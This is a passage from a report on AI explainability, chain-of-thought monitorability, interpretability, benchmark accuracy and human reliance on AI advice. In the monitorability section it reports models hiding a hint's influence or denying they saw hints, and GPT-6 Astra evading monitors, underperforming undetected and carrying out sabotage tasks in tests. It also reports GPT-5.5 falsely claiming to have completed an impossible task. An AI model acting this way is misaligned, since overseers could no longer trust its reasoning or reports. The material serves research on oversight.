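The choice of judge matters even within Young's own data. Young also used an automatic procedure that accepted any reasoning containing certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three models. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning actually depended on the hint. The two approaches gave these rates:

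| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data labelled as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The difference is largest for the professor hint. A model may write that a professor favours option B, claim to work out the problem independently and then choose B. Its reasoning contains the key phrases but presents the professor's opinion as irrelevant when it was probably decisive. The reasoning therefore shows that the model noticed the hint, but probably not why it chose B.

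The test has other weaknesses. Each model answered each question only once without a hint, and almost any extra sentence can change an answer, so the hint may not have caused all 10,276 changes. The test also counts only omissions, so a model that ended every chain of thought with "I relied on the hint" would score 100%, including those where the hint had made no difference.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection has some merit, since an account can leave out one influence and be truthful about the others. But if the branch manager's remark turned an approval into a refusal, the applicant needs to know about the remark above all. EU law also entitles her to an explanation of the procedure the bank actually applied, and an account that omits the decisive step does not explain that procedure.

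Most people never see a model's chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint changed a model's answer and found that the model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of them and nowhere in another 11.8%. A person who read only the final answer would therefore have learned of the hint in about a third of cases. Models' accounts are also sometimes false. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models denied seeing any hint in a question and then used it.

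### Reasoning that a model needs

Most planted hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. When a hint takes work to use, the written reasoning reveals its use more often. Suppose the hint gives the answer as the remainder when 7 × 8 + 5 is divided by 4, with A standing for 0, B for 1 and so on. Dividing 61 by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, so the hint points to B. A model that can't do this in a single step has to write out the calculation to use the hint, and anyone reading the reasoning will see it.

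Scott Emmons and colleagues found this pattern in Google's Gemini models in 2025. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated the experiment with eleven models from several developers, and the result held generally. For hints of this type, the judge checked whether the reasoning showed the intermediate steps.

This helps with detecting complicated plans, but the protection may weaken as models improve, because a calculation that one model has to write down may be easy enough for its successor to do without writing. Some of the written reasoning can also have no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often continue to write reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether they change what follows, and concludes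 that how much the reasoning matters depends on the difficulty of the task.

Developers can also damage this evidence by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that training with badly designed rewards can make a model's reasoning less revealing. It lists other dangers, such as penalising a model for suspicious thoughts, which may teach it not to write them down.

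Training might also help, but a model trained to mention hints could learn only to pass the test. One experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) guards against this by training a model on mathematics problems without hints and adding incorrect hints only after training.

### The monitorability of GPT-6 Astra

A company that runs AI agents wants to know whether reading their reasoning would reveal misbehaviour. Researchers call this monitorability. It is less demanding than faithfulness, because an agent's reasoning can omit many influences and still make it obvious that the agent is about to break into another company's systems, as it did in the records of the Hugging Face attack.

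OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, so the company thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

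OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. However, the system card, the longer technical report on the model, also covers tests in which OpenAI did nothing to encourage evasion. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the card that reports lower monitorability in the company's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

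Better behaviour may not make up for this. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 90 cases, while a newer one misbehaves 50 times and monitors catch 30. The company misses 20 incidents with the newer model, compared with 10 with the older one. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Much of that difference is probably real improvement, but some of it could be due to misbehaviour that was harder to spot.

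Changes in how developers build models may further reduce monitorability. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing each word. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

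### Tracing a model's internal steps

Researchers who don't trust a model's own account can examine its internal computation instead. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is very critical of post-hoc explanations but argues for keeping this kind of technical analysis, as long as nobody presents it as an explanation of the world.

The main difficulty is that a single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons tells people very little. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe a way around this:

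1. Train a substitute for the parts of the network that contain these neurons. The substitute produces nearly the same results from millions of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. People can often give a feature a name, such as "Texas".
2. Run the substitute on one prompt and add corrections wherever its results differ from the original's.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the final answer, and draw the strongest connections as a graph.
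4. Change some features in the original model and see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". If the graph is right, replacing the Texas features with those for California should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. This result is much stronger evidence than a plausible graph because it confirmed a prediction about the original model that could have failed.

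The method can also show when a chain of thought is false. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out its last digit along another, but when asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one. In another case, the researchers gave it a hard calculation and a user's suggested answer. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from the suggestion to find intermediate steps that would lead there, while its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation. This comes closer to direct evidence of unfaithfulness than a planted-hint test can, because researchers can see the hint's influence inside the network.

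However, the researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they caution that even their successful examples capture a small part of what happens in the model. Without the corrections, the substitute predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. The corrections make the substitute's numbers match the original's, but nobody can interpret the corrections themselves. The graphs also take as given which earlier words the model attends to, so they leave out any part of the reasoning that consists of selecting those words.

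A successful intervention therefore shows that the Texas features mattered, but it doesn't rule out other influences. A bank could use the method to discover that a model relies on an applicant's postcode, but would struggle to prove that the model ignores it.

### Whether interpretability can become reliable

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability research could eventually work like a brain scan for AI. Developers would check each new model for tendencies to deceive or seek power, correct what they found and check the model again. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In support, he described an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

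Amodei also argued more generally that neural networks, unlike brains, let researchers record every internal value and repeat any experiment exactly. Progress had also been fast, from finding a few readable features in small models to finding tens of millions in a commercial one. But he feared that AI would become extremely powerful before the research was ready, so he wanted more people to work on the research.

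In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls the research valuable but doubts that it will ever give high confidence that a model is safe. Current tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, and that part could contain a dangerous tendency. Researchers can also misread the features they do find. Finding signs of deception is therefore much easier than showing that there are none. Nanda is no more optimistic about the alternatives, because a capable model could behave well whenever it detected signs of a test. He recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

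Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the title of Nanda's essay suggests. A tool that detects most problems could meet Amodei's goal and still be unreliable in Nanda's sense. Suppose 10% of new models have a dangerous fault and a scan finds it in 80% of those. If the scan never raises a false alarm, about 2.2% of the models that pass will still be dangerous (2 out of 92). A different check that also finds 80% of faults would reduce this to about 0.4%, but only if it were as likely to find the faults the scan missed as any others. It might not be, because a model that hides its intentions well might evade both.

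Nanda has the better argument about whether a clean scan could justify trusting a model. In Amodei's exercise, the teams knew something was wrong and had to find out what. A developer who scans a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and nobody has measured how often a scan would miss a fault that arose naturally in training. Amodei's case for investing in the research is still strong, and the results for Astra make it stronger. OpenAI concludes from them that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought. But internal methods are no more reliable just because chain-of-thought monitoring is getting worse.

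### What a passed test shows

A method that passes one test can do badly on another. Grad-CAM was one of the few methods to pass the tests of Adebayo and colleagues. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) later produced certified versions of maps from several methods, removed the pixels each map marked as most important, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Confidence should fall sharply if a map marks the pixels that matter. Among maps that covered the input image, Grad-CAM's led to the smallest fall.

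A test can show that an explanation is wrong, but a pass shows only that the test did not refute the explanation in the cases tried. How far that result extends to other cases depends on how the researchers chose the test cases. In most of these experiments, the researchers picked the datasets and wrote the hints themselves, so the results are test estimates that may not carry over to a bank's applicants.

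An auditor could do better by planting the branch manager's remark in randomly chosen loan files from the bank's own records. If the remark changed the decision in 300 of them and the model's reasoning cited it as a factor every time, the auditor could be 95% confident that the reasoning leaves it out in less than about 1% of such cases. The auditor would still not know whether the reasoning leaves out an applicant's postcode when the postcode affects the decision.

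## Measurements of accuracy on benchmarks and in use

AI systems became much more accurate on standard tests between late 2025 and late 2026. They improved less steadily at indicating when they lack the information to answer, and they are still far less reliable on long tasks than on short ones. Outside testers have also found that some systems used in hospitals and law firms are much less accurate than their vendors claimed.

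### Thousands of difficult questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of language models' knowledge and whether they acknowledge gaps in it. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The first version of the test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed or revised ambiguous ones. The researchers tried the questions on leading models to make sure the questions were hard enough.

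One question asks for the heat content of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28 is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as abstaining. The models can't search the web and are told that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model grades the answers. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives did.

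They report three main figures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **The hallucination rate** is the share of the remaining questions to which it gives a wrong answer, instead of abstaining or being partially correct.
- **The index** is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, gave wrong answers to about 37% (86% of the remaining 43%), and abstained or was partially correct on only 6%. Its score of 20 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* index confirms this, since the score is 57 minus 37.

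These questions are deliberately hard, and GPT-5.5 would make fewer mistakes on the questions people usually ask. If it were wrong this often in ordinary use, it would be useless to most professionals. The test also has no human baseline. A tax lawyer might beat every model on tax law and do terribly on the other 41 topics.

### Knowing more and admitting ignorance

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, the best index was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. All but three of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The best score on the original 6,000 questions then rose quickly:

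| When | Model with the best index | Index |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| Soon afterwards | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
| By March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 |
| By August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 43 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |

Artificial Analysis reports that the highest accuracy rose from 39% to 67% over the same period. Much of the improvement therefore came from an increase in the models' knowledge.

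Models did not become correspondingly better at abstaining. In the original results, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave false answers to about 49% of all questions. GPT-5.5 reduced this to 37%, but only because it knew more answers. When it didn't know the answer, it was slightly more likely than GPT-5 to give a false one. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead despite a hallucination rate of 88%. Claude Fable 5 also scored high because of its accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5's hallucination rate rose to 50% because the model answered more often when it was unsure.

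A low hallucination rate is not enough either. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that probably declined to answer almost every question. A model that always abstained would score zero on the index, and Jackson and colleagues note that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

### The same score with fewer wrong answers

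Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced at the end of September 2026, abstains far more than its competitors. On the original questions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*, it was right 51% of the time and had a hallucination rate of 15%, compared with 63% and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Argon therefore gave wrong answers to about 7% of all questions and Astra to about 19%. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives both models an index of 44. (Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* puts Astra's hallucination rate at 54%, which would make its index 43.)

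The two models are equally good only if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If each wrong answer subtracts three points instead of one, Argon scores about 29 and Astra about 6. A student looking for ideas might prefer Astra, because it answers more questions correctly. A pharmacist checking doses should prefer Argon, though she would have to look up many answers herself.

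Artificial Analysis has since replaced the test with a second version of 3,000 questions. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on it, at 4%. This rate is a share of the questions Argon didn't answer correctly, so it must have given wrong answers to less than 4% of all questions. The best index is 54, for Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon, which has a hallucination rate of 11%. The highest accuracy is 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1, which has an index of 46.

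Those figures are enough to work out roughly how often Carbon and Fable 5.1 were right and wrong:

| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partially correct | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 51% | 7% | 42% | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

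(Carbon's figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Scores from the two versions of the benchmark are not comparable. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it, although Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. The drop in Argon's hallucination rate from 15% to 4% between benchmark versions doesn't show that Google improved the model.

Within each version, however, the comparison suggests that developers can greatly reduce false statements if they accept that the model will answer fewer questions. One would expect this if hallucination persists partly because most tests reward guessing. Carbon answers about nine percentage points fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers. It still fails to give a fully correct answer to about 41% of the questions.

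Access to a search engine should help with many of those. Google DeepMind (2025) tests models on factual questions both with and without search. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the questions with search and 35% lower on those that relied on the model's memory. Google ran these tests on its own models. Even Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 15 models it ranked, scored only 68.8% overall.

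### Reliability on long tasks

A model that answers single questions well can still fail at long tasks, where one early mistake may spoil everything after it. METR records how long skilled people take on tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the agents' success rate to the time people needed. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

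In December 2025 METR estimated the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. The 80% figure is closer to what employers would care about, since few would keep an assistant who failed at half of her tasks, but it still allows one failure in five.

Many uses need much higher reliability. If the same curve held up to 99% success, Opus 4.5 would reach that level only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. This is a crude extrapolation, not a measurement, but it illustrates why a model that can sometimes do an afternoon's work may still need someone to check a much shorter job.

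METR's longest estimates are also uncertain because it has few tasks that take people more than a day. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over 20 hours. By May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that were unreliable with its current tasks.

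An agent's failures do more damage when it reports success. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that the model falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of attempts, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. An employer who counted finished tasks by reading the agent's reports would overestimate its accuracy.

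### Sepsis alerts in Michigan

Developers run most benchmarks before anyone relies on a system. Once a system is in use, outsiders can compare its performance with the vendor's claims if they can find out the correct answers.

Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

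In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They identified 2,552 sepsis cases from diagnosis codes, treatment records and signs of organ damage. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It would have missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%.

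The model classified roughly 80% of all stays correctly, whereas one that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly. A fairer comparison is with the doctors, who had not promptly given antibiotics to 183 of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, or 7% of all sepsis cases. These patients might have benefited from the alerts, but to help them, staff would have had to deal with more than 6,000 false alarms.

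Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. Retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have improved the AUC, but choosing a different alert level could not have, because the AUC covers every possible level. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it.

A second Michigan study, published in 2024, suggested that even the original model's better results could be misleading. It covered about 77,000 patients from 2018 to 2020. The model's AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the entire hospital stay, but 0.62 for only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. For only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, the model did little better than guessing. It seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and by then they had less need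 of a warning.

The pandemic then changed the mix of patients. Across 24 American hospitals, the number of daily sepsis alerts from Epic's model rose by 43% in the spring of 2020, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off that April because of spurious alerts. Any accuracy figure from 2019, however carefully measured, would have been a poor guide to the model's accuracy the following spring. This kind of change, called distribution shift, can also make the accuracy figures that providers must declare under the AI Act unreliable.

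### Legal research tools

Legal publishers sell AI tools that search a database of cases and statutes and write an answer with citations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three of these tools, along with GPT-4, on 202 questions about American law. They checked each answer by hand and counted it as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source for something the source didn't support.

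Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Searching a legal database therefore reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them. The test had only 202 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for Westlaw's rate runs from about 27% to 40%.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, replied that its own tests showed the tool to be about 90% accurate. Magesh and colleagues had rated only 42% of its answers as accurate and the rest as hallucinated or incomplete. Both figures could have been reported honestly, because the researchers included difficult questions and some with false premises, such as why a judge dissented in a case where she had joined the majority, while Thomson Reuters said that its tests reflected how customers used the product. The researchers described their questions and grading in detail, but customers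 could not check the company's. Either figure would be more useful to a law firm that knew how closely the test questions resembled its own.

The study had no human baseline. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, included one in an October 2025 report. The company gave the same set of about 200 legal research questions to three specialist products, ChatGPT and lawyers. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. This is encouraging, although the score also gave credit for citing good sources and for writing an answer suitable for a client. The report didn't include any of the three tools that Magesh and colleagues tested, so it doesn't show whether those have improved.

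An average score can also hide an error that ruins a whole document. Artificial Analysis tests longer legal work, such as writing memos from case files, with 120 private tasks. In the test's second version, three AI judges check each document against the files, and a task scores zero if the document contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This scoring is closer to how a court would react to an invented precedent, though nobody has shown that the AI judges catch every material hallucination.

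### Breast cancer screening in Germany

Some systems do at least as well in use as their developers hoped. In Germany's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists independently examine each woman's scans. A January 2025 study by Nora Eisemann and colleagues followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used an AI system that marked scans as normal when its confidence was high and displayed an alert if the radiologist was about to dismiss a scan it had rated highly suspicious.

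Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They called slightly fewer women back for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. About 18% of the women they called back had cancer, compared with 15% when radiologists worked without AI. The reference standard was a biopsy, which is much more reliable than a diagnosis code, and the human baseline was the programme's ordinary practice.

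The AI system's warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses that radiologists might otherwise have missed. Radiologists also investigated about 8,000 examinations that the system had marked as normal and found 20 cancers. A programme that had accepted all of those normal results without further investigation would have missed these cancers.

The comparison wasn't randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the system. They might have used it more often for certain kinds of scans, although the researchers adjusted for differences they could measure. The study also doesn't show how many cancers both the radiologists and the system missed, because women with apparently normal scans did not have biopsies. Some of those cancers are diagnosed before the next screening, and researchers can count them, but that takes about two years. By then, a developer that updates its software every few months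 would have released several newer versions.

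## Experiments with people: whether accurate and explained advice leads to better decisions

A doctor, loan officer or judge usually makes the final decision, so an accurate system helps only if people follow its advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. In most experiments, AI advice makes people more accurate, but they still do worse than the person or the AI, whichever is better, would have done alone. Explanations tend to make people more willing to follow advice, but there is much less evidence that they help people notice when it is wrong.

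### Hotel reviews

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews and earned 12 cents for every correct answer. For each review, they gave a first answer, saw the AI system's advice and could then change their answer. Participants who received advice without explanations were right 55.5% of the time before seeing it and 53.9% afterwards.

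The advice people saw in this experiment was right only half the time, because the researchers deliberately chose eight reviews the system got right and eight it got wrong. Buijsman cites the result as a case of accurate advice failing to improve decisions, since the system was 86% accurate, but that was its accuracy on ordinary test data. The advice in the experiment could hardly have made people more accurate unless they could tell when to ignore it.

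Participants could not tell good advice from bad. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched 30% of the time. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they switched 28% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people could recognise bad advice because they resisted it in 72% of cases. But participants also resisted good advice in 70% of cases, so their resistance seems more likely to reflect a general reluctance to change their minds.

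Experiments in which the advice was accurate give a better idea of how much it helps. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) summarises several. In one, also about fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI system's explained advice, while the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. The advice gave people about two-thirds of the improvement they would have got by always following it. In another, people's estimates of house prices were wrong by $331,000 on average without help and by $232,000 with it, while the system's own estimates were wrong by $200,000.

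People also adjust too little to how accurate a system is. Buijsman describes a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which participants who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told that it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. Seeing how the model actually performed had a somewhat larger effect. Agreement settled at about 75% when the model had been right 55% of the time, and at 85–90% when it had always been right.

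### Recruiters with better and worse advice

More accurate advice could lead to worse decisions if it makes people stop checking. Suppose a recruiter never makes a mistake when she reads an application carefully. If her system is right only 60% of the time, she reads every application carefully and gets every decision right. With a system that is right 95% of the time, she may decide that reading isn't worth the trouble, follow its advice, and make five mistakes in every 100 decisions.

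Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this idea with 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua could check every decision. Some recruiters had no AI advice, and each of the others had a system that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time. Dell'Acqua told them how accurate their system was, and they practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

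Recruiters' decisions only weakly support the paper's best-known claim, that recruiters did worse with the 85% system than with the 75% one. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without advice, about two percentage points more often with the 85% system, and about three points more often with the 75% system. If the two systems had the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The gap is clearer on a ten-point score that also reflects recruiters' confidence, but it is only about 0.2 points and borderline significant.

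The evidence on effort is stronger, though it doesn't quite fit the title. Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application both without advice and with the 85% system, but nine or ten seconds longer with the 75% system. So the better system did not make recruiters less careful than having no advice, but the worse one seems to have made them more careful. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions said the better system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". This difference in wording may have caused part of the difference in effort.

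Collins also notes that recruiters with the 85% system were right only about 74% of the time, so they would have gained more than ten percentage points by accepting every recommendation. Even those with the almost perfect system were right only about 85% of the time, because they overruled it in about 15% of cases. Under-reliance therefore reduced accuracy far more than any loss of attention did.

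Collins concludes that people should not do simple prediction tasks like this at all. That is reasonable when a firm wants to predict one test score. But most employers care about other qualities too, and often have no score to show whether the recruiter or the system judged those qualities better.

### Explanations that persuade

If people reject good advice because they don't understand it, explanations might help. Bansal and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had found this benefit mostly when the AI system was much more accurate than people. In those studies, anything that made people agree with the system would have improved their results. A fairer test needed a system about as accurate as the people it advised, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

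In one experiment, researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI system's answer and its stated confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words that had most influenced the answer.

People working alone were right about beer reviews 82% of the time, and the system alone was right 84% of the time. Together they reached 89%, or 88% when the system also explained its advice. Advice also helped in the other tasks, but explanations brought no measurable improvement over simply stating the system's confidence.

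The average combined opposite effects in two of the three tasks, where explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were the exception, perhaps because most people could spot the system's mistakes there without help. Better explanations didn't solve the problem. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones, so a reader convinced by the argument for a wrong option would have accepted it.

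An explanation that makes people follow advice more often, whether or not the advice is right, can still improve their decisions overall. Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. Without explanations, she follows 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so 780 of her decisions are right. With explanations, she follows 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so 860 of her decisions are right, but she catches only 50 of the system's 100 errors instead of 60. The explanations have helped if the bank employs her to make accurate decisions, but they have made her less effective if her job is to catch the system's mistakes.

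Later experiments mostly fit this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed right advice or overruled wrong advice more often when they saw explanations, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

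More encouragingly, Schemmer and colleagues found that people switched to right advice 39% of the time, instead of 30%, when they saw highlights of the words that had influenced the system. Their resistance to wrong advice hardly changed. But the two groups' final accuracy, 56.3% and 53.9%, did not differ significantly.

Language models may make the problem worse because they can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or consistent. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low, because people with low trust are more likely to reject good advice and to read the explanation critically.

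### Explanations that make checking easier

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations helped people reject wrong advice when the task was hard but the explanation was easy to check. Participants had to find the correct exit from a maze, with an AI system's prediction to help them. A large maze can take minutes to solve, but anyone can trace a suggested route with a finger and see whether it runs through a wall.

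*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) uses the same idea to make sense of many conflicting studies. It argues that explanations rarely help because most don't let people verify the answer. For example, a list of the words that influenced the system doesn't tell a reader whether a hotel review is fake. She still has to judge that herself, and the list gives her a reason to agree with the system.

For a loan officer, this means some explanations are much more useful than others. If the stated reason for recommending refusal is a missed payment in March, and the system shows her the entry, she can check whether the payment belongs to this applicant. If the stated reason is that applicants with this combination of income and employment tend to default, she has nothing to check, because nobody knows yet whether this one will. A bank can pay for explanations that point to the evidence and for the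 time its staff need to look at it.

Explanations and evidence can also help only if people look at them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the system's explanations more reported relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the system less. These are only correlations, and the first was weak. The evidence may have made people sceptical, or sceptical people may have gone looking for evidence.

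### Results across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Compared with that better performer, the combination tended to do better when it was the person and worse when it was the AI.

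Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 420 papers that hardly overlapped with the first set. They again found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. If the better one averages 80 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the pair averages 76.5. The results varied greatly between experiments, and only 54 experiments measured the AI system alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, with small checks by the researchers.

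In the newer analysis, people gained more from AI in studies where its advice came with explanations. The gain is measured against people working alone, so this may not contradict Bansal and colleagues. If most of these systems were better than the people they advised, explanations would produce the same result just by making people agree with the AI more often. The comparison is also between separate studies, which may have differed in other ways, such as the task or the quality of the system, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the link between explanations and larger gains as a hypothesis for future experiments.

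People also did better when they and the AI system handled different parts of a task. This somewhat supports Buijsman's preference for giving AI a separate role instead of asking a person to approve its verdicts, but this evidence has the same weakness.

### Doctors with language models

Trials with doctors have produced mixed results. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2025 trial, the same team asked 92 doctors to make decisions about patients' treatment. Using GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 points, to about the level it reached alone.

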